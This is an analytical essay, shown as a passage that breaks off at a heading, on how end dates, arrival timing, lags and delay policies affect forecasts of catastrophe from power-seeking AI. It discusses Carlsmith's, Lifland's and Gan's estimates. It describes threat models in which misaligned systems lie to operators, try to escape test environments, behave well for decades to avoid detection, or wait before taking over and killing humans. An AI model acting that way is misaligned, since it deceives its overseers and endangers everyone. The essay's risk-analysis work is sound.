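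An estimate of the risk up to a given date also doesn't describe the condition the world will be in on that date. Lifland raised a related objection in his review. He thought Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when it was more useful to ask how they might make one extremely unlikely. He compared this to strategy board games, in which good players look for positions that will probably win instead of thinking only about how not to lose. Lifland's final goal is a world in which well-aligned AI systems have reduced the chance that anyone creates a dangerous one to essentially zero. Intermediate positions might include an agreement among the major developers to slow down, or the use of safer AI to police the creation of dangerous systems.

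Lifland's objection was to the structure of the argument, not to the year 2070. He thought the six premises led people to imagine one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would take over. Safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that takes over, which becomes harder as the number of developers grows. A very high probability of catastrophe might then be justified but still feel overconfident to someone working through the premises.

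Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too much, including the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland accepted that other kinds of disaster were out of scope, but maintained that forecasters still need to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not those states are ideal.

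An estimate with an end date makes this problem worse. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers imply a 60% chance that the world has APS systems but no catastrophe by 2070. Some of those worlds would have solved the problem and others would only have been lucky so far, but the estimate counts them all as successes. Suppose that in worlds making up 10 of those 60 percentage points, many groups could still release a dangerous system, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year. Over the fifty years after 2070, about 40% of those worlds would suffer a catastrophe, which would add 4 points to the total risk, more than late arrivals can add.

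Shorter timelines do not remove this part of the omission. If the probability of arrival by 2070 rises from 65% to 95%, the share of worlds that have APS systems in 2070 and have not suffered a catastrophe rises from 60% to about 87%. The omitted risk then depends less on APS systems that arrive after 2070 and more on how stable those worlds are.

Carlsmith's report describes one such unstable world, in which people contain misaligned systems without defeating them and so end up sharing power with them. He thought the situation would already be dire by then and might not last. Systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power, and their continued presence would give them chances to do so.

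Later risk is also relevant to Bensinger's complaint about the 95% confidence that a 5% estimate implies. He thought the world already looked like one in which the catastrophe would happen by default, and he asked what further evidence could raise Carlsmith's estimate if the existing evidence did not. He argued that if the prediction is true, long and careful study should not leave someone about 94% confident that it is false.

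Carlsmith answered with the example of an imaginary forecaster, Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions. People should give Bob's next prediction a low probability even if it is about to come true. Carlsmith said his estimate would be higher if a field as established as climate science had reached a consensus on higher numbers, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead expected this one.

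The cutoff explains little of this disagreement. If the conditional risk stays at 7.9% and every world that gets through the arrival of APS systems is safe from then on, removing the date lowers Carlsmith's confidence from 95% to 92%. Bensinger would presumably find 92% confidence that the catastrophe will never happen harder to accept than the original claim. Carlsmith never made the open-ended claim, and because his estimate ended at 2070, he didn't have to judge how safe the surviving worlds would be.

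### Why someone might still prefer a near date

People can check a forecast for a nearer date sooner, but even a forecast for 2070 will be checked too late to show anyone making decisions now whose judgment to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem with the questions about 2050 and 2100 in its tournament. Instead of relying on events to reward accuracy, it scored participants partly on how well they predicted each other's answers. Forecasters do have better evidence about near dates, however. Carlsmith noted that the timing of APS systems affects how much people can learn about them from present-day AI.

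A near end date also suits people who care mostly about those already alive. For them, a catastrophe in 2080 is much better than one in 2060, because people get up to twenty more years and many of those now living will have died of other causes. Some philosophers hold that creating more happy people does not make the world better, or that future people's welfare counts for less. On these views, most of the loss from a catastrophe falls on the people alive when it happens, so its date matters a great deal.

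The third reason for a near date is that people can do more about risks in the near future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one stretch of time such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many such stretches. If the period risk r is the same in each of N periods, then:

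Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's billion-year scenario, in which Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that this is a reduction in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to be below two in a million per century, whereas many writers on the subject put the current century's risk at 15% to 20%. Thorstad also objects that people alive today have little control over risk in the distant future, so discussing cumulative risk draws attention away from what they can change.

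Carlsmith's 5.1% is close to a period risk, since it covers about half a century. If the same risk recurred every half-century, the total would reach 41% after ten of them. If all the danger comes with the arrival of APS systems and then passes, the total never exceeds 7.9%. The 5.1% estimate is compatible with both cases, so we can't infer from it how much risk falls after 2070.

Thorstad's point about control supports having some cutoff, but not one as early as 2070. He doubts that people can affect risk a thousand or a million centuries from now, but accepts that they can reduce it in nearby centuries. Decisions about how to build and govern the first APS systems could easily affect the risk in 2080.

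In the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, Ord disputed the criticism of Bostrom. He argued that Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance that risk will fall to the level of the safest species, whether or not the policy being evaluated causes the fall. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so such low levels of risk do occur. Ord thought it would be more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Someone replied that this was the main point of disagreement and asked for his reasons.

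Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends a similar view with rough numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would get that far without suffering another. These doubts divide the value of preventing the first catastrophe by 100, but that value is still enormous if the future could hold enough people. One commenter replied that the case for reducing risk now depends on believing that some technology, probably very advanced AI, can end nearly all other dangers, and that people who doubt such AI is possible will find the case less persuasive.

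Both sides of this dispute need an estimate of the risk after the cutoff to work out the value of surviving until then. Humanity can expect about 4 more centuries at a constant risk of 20% per century and 99 at 1%, so preventing a catastrophe now saves about 25 times as many centuries at the lower risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued on similar grounds that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

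Thorstad's 2023 paper shows that treating omitted risk as zero can greatly change a cost-effectiveness estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, which left out every other threat. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it stayed at $18 to $50.

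Ord broadly agreed that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of lowering it in this one, and said he had made this point in his book *The Precipice*. He also agreed that humanity must bring risk down and then keep it down, a condition he calls existential security. One of his proposals is a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a shrinking share of a fixed total of acceptable risk. On this view, a low probability of catastrophe by 2070 is worth far more if the danger is likely to stay low afterward, and forecasters would have to estimate the later risk separately.

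## Why the danger premises also depend on the date

Dividing out the first premise measures danger only if an arrival in 2065 is as dangerous as one in 2030 and any catastrophe follows arrival immediately. Carlsmith's premises guarantee neither. The third premise is about how hard it is to make APS systems safe by the time people can build them, which depends on how much safety work they have done by then. The fourth and fifth describe events that take time. A person who changes their timelines should therefore usually reconsider their credences in the danger premises too.

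### Whether early arrival is worse

When Carlsmith gave his 40% for alignment difficulty, the third premise, he expected fully aligned systems to be very hard to build but added that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Researchers have that time only if the systems arrive late. Someone who expects APS systems in 2030 has to judge the premise by what researchers can learn in a few years, with about as many people as work on the problem now. Soares and Aschenbrenner reasoned this way in their reviews of the report, and each gave humanity better odds if the systems came later.

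Earlier systems also provide evidence. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for misaligned power-seeking by systems weak enough for people to correct, such as lying to operators or trying to break out of a test environment. The longer these occur before the dangerous systems arrive, the more time researchers and governments have to understand them and respond. If highly capable systems follow within months, the evidence may come too late to change anyone's decisions.

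This argument depends on the time between the first warnings and the dangerous systems, which isn't necessarily longer if the systems arrive later. An arrival in 2060 after a sudden jump in ability would give people less warning than an arrival in 2035 after ten years of steady progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for early arrival on this basis. The post attributes to OpenAI a strategy that assumes the safest path is an early start followed by a gradual takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from moderately advanced AI to much more capable AI.

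Part of the case for an early start comes from hardware. Computing power gets cheaper and more plentiful over time, so if the crucial algorithms come late, developers may already have enough to run a very capable system in large numbers, or on equipment small enough to escape notice. A shortage of computing power would limit systems developed earlier and make large projects easier to see. This argument is stronger if the algorithms arrive suddenly, since steady improvement would use up the spare computing power along the way.

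Extra years may also be worth less than they seem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon. If the field changes its methods before APS systems arrive, some of the work done in the meantime will no longer apply. The paper also observes that researchers have put far more effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive than into studying how the arrival date affects the risk. Most estimates of that effect are therefore personal judgments.

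Many people who work on AI risk think early arrival is more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good people can do if AGI comes soon with how much they can do if it comes later. It treats the higher risk of AI takeover under short timelines as an important point, but argues that this doesn't settle which case people should prepare for. Someone can accept this argument about priorities and still think takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon.

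### Lifland's forecasts by arrival date

In September 2022 Lifland asked forecasters how the risk varies with the arrival date, in a discussion called *Forecasting thread*, and gave his own numbers. His overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was about 50%. He divided the other 50 points among the ways in which things might go well:

- In 10 points, alignment turns out not to be very hard, and ordinary safety efforts are enough.
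- In 20 points, people solve it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI systems but without much help from governments or agreements between developers.
- In 20 points, people solve it through hard technical work, and coordination slows development enough to give them a long time with systems that are useful to study but not yet too dangerous.

Lifland thought the arrival date mattered little in the first case. He thought it mattered most in the second, where a later arrival gives more time for technical work and for more people to join the field. He had some doubt about this, because under some assumptions a later arrival leaves people less time with strong systems, which are the most useful to study. In the third case he wasn't sure a later arrival would help, since the leading developers by then might not care about alignment, which would make coordination harder.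 He guessed that it would help slightly, because it would probably come with more warning shots.

His conditional risk fell from 65% for an arrival before 2025 to 60% for 2025–30, 55% for 2030–40, 50% for 2040–60 and 45% after 2060. He gave those periods probabilities of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. If catastrophe follows arrival at once, each period adds its probability multiplied by its conditional risk. The period from 2030 to 2040, for instance, adds 0.28 × 0.55, or 15.4 percentage points. Adding up the periods gives the risk for each possible cutoff:

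| Cutoff | AGI has arrived | Risk by the cutoff | Average conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 5% | 61% |
| 2040 | 37% | 21% | 56% |
| 2060 | 62% | 33% | 54% |
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the risk divided by the probability of arrival, the same division that gave 7.9% for Carlsmith. Between a 2030 cutoff and no cutoff, the total risk rises ninefold, while the average conditional risk falls by only about a sixth. The choice of end date therefore makes Lifland look either fairly relaxed or very worried, although his estimate of the conditional risk hardly varies with the date. Assuming a constant conditional risk introduces only a small error in his case.

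The last row assumes that the 38% is all probability that AGI arrives eventually. If some of it is probability that AGI never arrives, the open-ended risk is lower than 50%. Lifland's numbers cover any existential catastrophe that AI causes, so his totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

### The same danger with 2026 timelines

Lifland's 2022 weights put the median arrival date at about 2050, and he has changed his mind several times since. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and the start of 2035 in January 2026. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's AGI medians about a year and a half sooner, which puts Lifland's around mid-2033.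 AI Futures Project reports that his timelines got slightly shorter again in August.

The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might impose, so Lifland's forecast of what will actually happen could be later.

To see what the shift does to the table, suppose that the probability of arrival is now 25% for 2025–30, 45% for 2030–40, 15% for 2040–60 and 15% after that. These weights are only an illustration, chosen to be compatible with a median in 2033. With Lifland's 2022 conditional risks left as they were, the totals become:

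| Cutoff | Risk with 2022 timelines | Risk with the illustrative 2026 timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 15% |
| 2040 | 21% | 40% |
| 2060 | 33% | 47% |
| None | 50% | 54% |

The risk by 2040 nearly doubles, but the open-ended risk rises by less than four percentage points. Most of the increase for 2040 is risk that the 2022 forecast placed after that year. The rest comes from AI arrival dates that have moved into more dangerous periods.

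That second effect is small because Lifland's conditional risks decline gently. The decline is steeper in the answers to a question that grew out of his discussion, in which Metaculus (2022) asked forecasters how the existential risk from AGI varies with its arrival date. The figures displayed there are 50% for arrivals up to the end of 2024, 50% for 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for the rest of the century. They come without reasons, and because the question closes in 2125, forecasters can't expect to learn how accurate they were. Still, a reasonable person could hold the view that AGI arriving in the late 2020s is about three times as dangerous as AGI arriving in the 2040s, as these figures imply.

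On that view, if the figure for 2060–99 also applies to any later arrival, the open-ended risk would be 22% with Lifland's 2022 timelines and 30% with the illustrative 2026 ones. The change in timelines alone would raise the probability of ever suffering the catastrophe by about a third. The average conditional risk also depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 50% for arrivals before 2030 and 22% for all arrivals. Someone who derived a conditional risk from an estimate ending in 2030 and applied it to every later arrival would get more than double the correct total.

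The earlier limit on how far timelines can move an estimate assumed a fixed conditional risk, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks early arrival is much worse. If, between 2021 and 2022, Carlsmith came to expect APS systems sooner, that alone might have led him to raise his credence that alignment is difficult. His conditional risk would then have gone up without any new evidence about how AI systems behave.

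### Catastrophe takes time

The other assumption was that there is no lag between arrival and catastrophe. If APS systems first become feasible in 2065, an estimate with a 2070 cutoff includes only catastrophes they cause within five years.

How much the cutoff leaves out depends on how long the lag is compared with the time remaining. Take only the arrivals that eventually end in catastrophe, and spread them evenly over the 45 years from 2025 to 2070. Let the lag follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of catastrophe in the next year is the same however long people have already waited. With a mean lag of *m* years, the share of these catastrophes that happens after the cutoff is:

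(m / 45) × (1 − e^(−45/m))

For a mean of 10 years this is 0.222 × 0.989, or 22%. The table gives the result for three mean lags, and then for arrivals in two particular years:

| Mean lag | Share after 2070, arrivals spread evenly | Share after 2070, arrival in 2030 | Share after 2070, arrival in 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | less than 0.1% | 8% |
| 10 years | 22% | 2% | 61% |
| 30 years | 52% | 26% | 85% |

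The length of the lag matters more than the exact shape of its distribution. If the lag were always ten years, every arrival after 2060 would miss the cutoff. That period covers 10 of the 45 years, or 22% again.

The assumption that arrivals are evenly spread matters more. If they all fall in the 2030s, a mean lag of 10 years pushes only 3% of the catastrophes past 2070, though a mean lag of 30 years still pushes 31% past it. People with short timelines can ignore the lag when the cutoff is 2070, unless they expect a slow catastrophe. But the lag matters when the cutoff is near: adding a mean lag of 10 years to Lifland's 2022 forecasts lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2040 from 21% to about 10%, while the open-ended risk stays at 50%.

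### Which premises absorb the lag

In Carlsmith's argument, the lag comes from the fourth and fifth premises. The first is true as soon as APS systems are feasible. The second and third describe incentives and technical difficulties that mostly exist already when the systems arrive. The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, which requires that developers have deployed misaligned systems and that those systems have had time to act. The fifth, disempowerment, requires more time for the problem to grow. The sixth is a judgment about how bad disempowerment would be and adds no further time.

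Two hypothetical reviewers agree with Carlsmith about everything. Both think that, if the first three premises hold, misaligned systems have a 65% chance of eventually doing a trillion dollars of damage, and that this damage has a 40% chance of eventually leading to disempowerment. Both also think that arrivals are spread evenly up to 2070 and that the mean lag is 10 years.

One reviewer forgets that the deadline applies to these premises and writes 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%. The other remembers it and reduces the product by 22%, to about 20%, perhaps by writing 60% and 34%. Their totals are 5.1% and 4.0%. With a mean lag of 30 years, the careful reviewer's total would be 2.5%, half the careless one's. The two hold the same beliefs, but anyone comparing their answers premise by premise would conclude that they disagree about whether people can contain misaligned AI.

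It isn't certain which of these reviewers Carlsmith resembles. The date heads his list of premises, so his credences should allow for the lag. He doubted the fourth premise because people might respond to early warnings, the systems might be limited, and everyone involved would have strong incentives to avoid such damaging mistakes. But he didn't mention, for either premise, that the process might still be under way in 2070, which suggests that his credences are close to what they would have been with no deadline. If he did also allow for a mean lag of 10 years, the 7.9% conditional risk corresponds to about a 10% chance that an arrival before 2070 ever ends in catastrophe. For a mean lag of 30 years, it corresponds to 16%.

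### Reasons to expect a short lag

The main reason to expect a short lag is that AI may take over the work of improving AI. Carlsmith didn't assume this would happen, but he thought if capabilities grew very quickly, people would have less time to gain experience with failures and correct them. A lead of a few months might also give an actor a much larger advantage over its rivals than it would today, and that actor might be a misaligned system.

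*AI 2027* describes such a case in detail. In the more pessimistic of its two endings, AI systems go from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year, reaching it in December 2027. They spend 2028 and 2029 building robots, factories and power plants, then kill almost everyone in 2030. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan asked Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, why such capable systems would wait two years. Lifland answered that they would lose little by waiting, because they would already control the situation and humans would be extremely unlikely to regain control. They would also want to be sure of surviving without human workers. He added that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing.

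Even in a story about very fast progress, the physical world adds a couple of years. Whether those years count as lag depends on which event the forecaster dates. Lifland put the point of no return, after which humans could no longer recover, at the end of 2027. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about permanent disempowerment, and one could say that it became true at that point or in 2030, when the humans found out. An estimate with a cutoff of 2028 would include this catastrophe only on the first reading.

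### Reasons to expect a long lag

The lag in Carlsmith's argument starts with APS systems, which may be far less capable than the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. In his discussion thread, Lifland said he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially on weaker definitions of AGI, so the world might have to wait for much stronger systems. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that different views about the length of this wait now explain much of the disagreement about risk. Its author suspects that many people who aren't particularly worried expect AGI very soon but expect what follows to take a very long time. They can agree with the most worried forecasters about when AGI will arrive and still give a much lower risk by 2070.

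In the podcast, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, to superintelligence. He thought there was about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten years. In August 2026 AI Futures Project revised its model to account for developers having to train a new system before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also thinks the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, which could shorten takeoffs. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks that allowing for this would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

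A long tail of this kind puts more catastrophes after the cutoff than the median lag suggests. If the lag from APS systems to catastrophe had a median of two years and a one in five chance of exceeding ten, its mean would be about 12 years under a lognormal distribution, a common choice for durations with a long upper tail. If arrivals were spread evenly up to 2070, 16% of the catastrophes would fall after the cutoff, compared with 6% under an exponential distribution with the same median. A reviewer who says "probably within a couple of years" may therefore still need to adjust their estimate noticeably for the deadline.

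Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median lag. Early in 2026, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AI better than top experts at nearly everything were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only 1.25 years. The gap between the median dates is larger because the first arrival date and the lag both have long tails, and adding them moves the second median later.

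Misaligned systems might also delay on purpose. Carlsmith pointed out that a system with long-term objectives may have good reason to behave well long after deployment, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk that people will detect and stop it. Its incentives might change only when other systems have disrupted civilization enough to improve its chances. It could do useful work for decades before then, and all the evidence during that time would suggest that the alignment problem was solved.

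Humans could also lose influence gradually, without any single system trying to seize power. Carlsmith thought that the behavior of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe even if each deployment carried only a small risk. People might see the failures getting worse and still not stop them, because anyone who held back would fall behind those who didn't. He compared this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments gave it high-level attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remained an unsolved problem more than thirty years later. He also noted that harm from AI might be far more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would make people respond faster. The comparison shows that a well-understood danger can continue for decades, but it's weak evidence about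 how long a gradual loss of influence to AI would take.

These two kinds of slow catastrophe affect different premises. If a system waits years before acting, the fourth premise stays false until it acts, and disempowerment may follow almost immediately. With a gradual loss of influence, a trillion dollars of damage might come early, and most of the delay would come before the fifth premise became true. Which premise a reviewer should adjust for the 2070 end date therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe they have in mind, though the total adjustment may be the same.

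If advanced AI arrives in the next decade, much risk remains after 2070 only if catastrophe follows slowly. Deploying AI and building factories take years, but 2070 is more than forty years away. If the lag between arrival and catastrophe were exponential with a mean of 30 years, about a quarter of the catastrophes from a 2030 arrival would happen after 2070. A lag that long would require something like AI systems waiting decades to act, or humans losing control gradually over decades. I know of no evidence that rules out either.

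### Telling safer arrivals from unfinished ones

A cutoff can make AI systems that arrive late look safer than they are. If systems have the same 10% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe whenever they arrive, with a mean lag of 10 years, the risk by 2070 is 9.8% for an arrival in 2030 and 3.9% for an arrival in 2065. The second figure is 60% lower only because the cutoff leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen.

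Lifland's forecasts don't have this problem because he set no deadline for the catastrophe, so his drop from 65% to 45% shows that he thinks later arrival is safer. The lag can't explain much of the drop in the Metaculus figures either. An arrival in 2050 would leave 75 years before that question closes, and even with a mean lag of 30 years, about 92% of the catastrophes would have happened by then.

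Carlsmith's format does not separate the two effects. A reviewer who gave lower credences in the fourth and fifth premises because they expected arrival in the 2060s might have thought that people would be better prepared by then, or only that little time would remain for a catastrophe before 2070. To separate these effects, each reviewer would also need to estimate the chance that an arrival in a given year ever leads to catastrophe, and how long after arrival the catastrophe would probably occur.

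## Delay and the premise that capable systems get built

Carlsmith's first premise is that building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. That somebody builds one is not itself among the six premises and is implied only by the fourth, which is about systems that developers have already deployed. A delay policy can hold back either feasibility or deployment, and each kind of delay changes different probabilities in the argument.

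### Feasible, attractive and deployed

The second premise, which comes between feasibility and deployment, is about incentives. In the list that opens his report, Carlsmith refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the list with his probabilities, he refers only to incentives to build them. He uses "incentives" broadly, so if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one.

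The third premise, about how hard it is to make the systems safe, can be true while no APS system is in use anywhere.

If governments halt AI research for some years, nobody learns how to build APS systems or makes them cheap enough during that time, so premise 1 becomes true later. If research continues but governments forbid deployment, the first three premises can all be true while the fourth stays false until the ban ends or somebody breaks it. Either policy can lower an estimate of the risk by 2070 even if nobody has learned how to make the systems safer.

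Real policies don't always fit one premise. If a company knows how to build an APS system and can pay for it, premise 1 is already true, even if the company decides to wait. A ban with heavy penalties might weaken the incentives in premise 2, or make dangerous systems less attractive to deploy, which is part of premise 3. Carlsmith lists regulation and liability among the pressures that could do this. If APS systems are already feasible today, a halt is too late to postpone premise 1 and can only affect what happens next.

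### A ten-year delay

Spread Carlsmith's 65% evenly over the 45 years from 2025 to 2070, and suppose that a research halt makes every arrival ten years later. Arrivals that would have come in the 2060s now come in the 2070s, after the cutoff. The other 35 years' worth still count:

65% × 35/45 ≈ 51%

51% × 7.9% ≈ 4.0%

The estimate falls by more than a fifth, from 5.1% to 4.0%, even though no system is safer. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is the probability of a catastrophe between 2070 and 2080.

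| Delay to every arrival | Arrival by 2070 | Risk by 2070 | Risk moved past 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 5.1% | 0 |
| 5 years | 58% | 4.6% | 0.6 points |
| 10 years | 51% | 4.0% | 1.1 points |
| 20 years | 36% | 2.9% | 2.3 points |
| 45 years | 0% | 0% | 5.1 points |

A real improvement in safety could also lower the risk by 2070 to 4.0%, if arrival dates stayed the same and the conditional risk fell from 7.9% to 6.1%. In that case, the 1.1-point reduction would be permanent.

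Dividing the total risk by premise 1 distinguishes a research halt from safer systems, because 4.0% divided by 51% is still 7.9%. The same check fails for a deployment ban. Suppose the systems become feasible on the original schedule, but a treaty delays their deployment by ten years. Premise 1 stays at 65%. Premise 4, also 65% originally, falls to 51%, because systems that become feasible after 2060 can't do any damage before 2070. The total is again 4.0%, but dividing it by 65% gives a conditional risk of 6.1%, as if the systems had become safer. Anyone comparing policies by conditional risk therefore needs to know whether a lower credence in premise 4 reflects better systems or a temporary ban.

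A delay's effect on the estimate depends on how likely the systems would be to arrive shortly before the end date without it. If they would otherwise arrive in the 2030s, a ten-year delay moves them to the 2040s, which greatly lowers an estimate for 2040 but leaves one for 2070 unchanged. Under the illustrative 2026 timelines used earlier, the delay would lower the probability of arrival by 2040 from 70% to 25%. With a constant conditional risk of 7.9%, the risk by 2040 would fall from 5.5% to 2.0%.

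So far the delay has only moved dates. Suppose that researchers use the ten years to make systems safer, and that each year of their work removes 2% of the remaining risk. The conditional risk then falls from 7.9% to 6.5%. The risk by 2070 would be 4.2% on the original schedule and 3.3% with the delay. Half of the fall from 5.1% to 3.3% is a real reduction in risk, and the other half comes from postponing catastrophes to the 2070s.

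### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a vulnerable situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as creating the first superintelligence, and doesn't depend on how long people take to get there.

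If all the danger from APS systems is step risk and nobody prepares during the wait, delay does not change the open-ended risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delay also prolongs people's exposure to natural disasters and human-made dangers. They may also have to get through other risky technological transitions without the help of superintelligence, which might have prevented further catastrophes.

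Suppose, for illustration, that these other dangers carry a 0.05% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Waiting ten years would then add about half a percentage point of risk, so it would lower total existential risk only if the conditional risk from AI fell from 7.9% to below about 7.4%. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out this added risk because it counts only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. The possibility of a war ending civilization before the systems arrived would even lower the estimate.

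### A model of slowing down

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built both kinds of risk into a model of a company developing AI. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At each moment, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in the next short period if none has happened yet, is:

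(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk here is the monthly danger of operating a model as capable as the current one. Step risk is the danger from each unit of progress toward a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

If a company goes at half speed, it spends twice as many months at each level of capability and accumulates twice as much state risk. It still takes the same steps, so the total step risk doesn't change. Going slower therefore increases total risk unless safety knowledge (S) grows enough in the extra months to outweigh the added exposure.

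Gan's main scenario assumes that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386. If the company pauses for a year at the start and continues its usual amount of safety research, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After twelve months, 36% of the original hazard, or 0.493, is left. Operating the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

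Gan chose the 8.3% to produce that result, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work so well. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represented that regime as a one-year pause. The 75% and the 18 months are also the group's judgments. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

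A more demanding rule lowers the risk much further. The company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, and 8% if it is only 69% as productive, the lowest level at which this rule keeps the monthly risk under the scenario's cap. Customers would receive no service until month 30.

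When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually raises the chance of catastrophe. Limiting the share of computing power used for capability research stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because this rule adds most of its delay late in the period, when the current models are most dangerous.

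In the model, a year's pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This result depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. Even under that assumption, the same kind of pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13.

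The 75% is also much higher than most estimates. Gan mentions a forecasting group's 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. But the 25% has an end date, while the 75% assumes that development has reached the dangerous period.

Gan's main scenario has its own cutoff, the point when AI surpasses the top experts, and counts no danger after it. Gan justifies this by supposing that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. If danger continues past that point, delay late in the period before it becomes more valuable, because what researchers learn during the delay also reduces the later danger.

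### Does safety come with time or with progress?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) view slowing down less favorably because they ask a different question, which is how fast technology as a whole should grow if some existing technology is already dangerous. Halting growth is then unsafe because the existing danger continues. Progress can reduce that danger by producing technical solutions and by making societies richer and therefore willing to give up more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

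The 2024 version of the paper adds that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which is the converse of Gan's point about state risk. On transitions, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage according to which running risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged. However, faster growth does add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

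Gan agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about exposure but differs from them, mainly about where protection comes from. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows with each month of research, whatever the company's models can do, so slowing capabilities gives safety a chance to catch up. If protection instead comes from technology and wealth, slowing everything delays the protection too. But a result about the growth of all technology is weak evidence against slowing one dangerous part of it while safety research continues. It is stronger evidence against halting progress in general, or indefinitely.

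Safety research might depend on progress in capabilities if researchers learn more from stronger models. Bostrom raised this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where, according to Gan, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Gan tested the idea with a one-year pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety research. In the main scenario, pausing at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge is useless for the final models, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once, a small difference next to the benefit of having the pause at all.

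Bostrom lists spare computing power, mentioned earlier as a reason to start early, among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements. A deployment ban has a similar problem if research continues, because the first systems released afterward could be far more capable than those the ban originally held back.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

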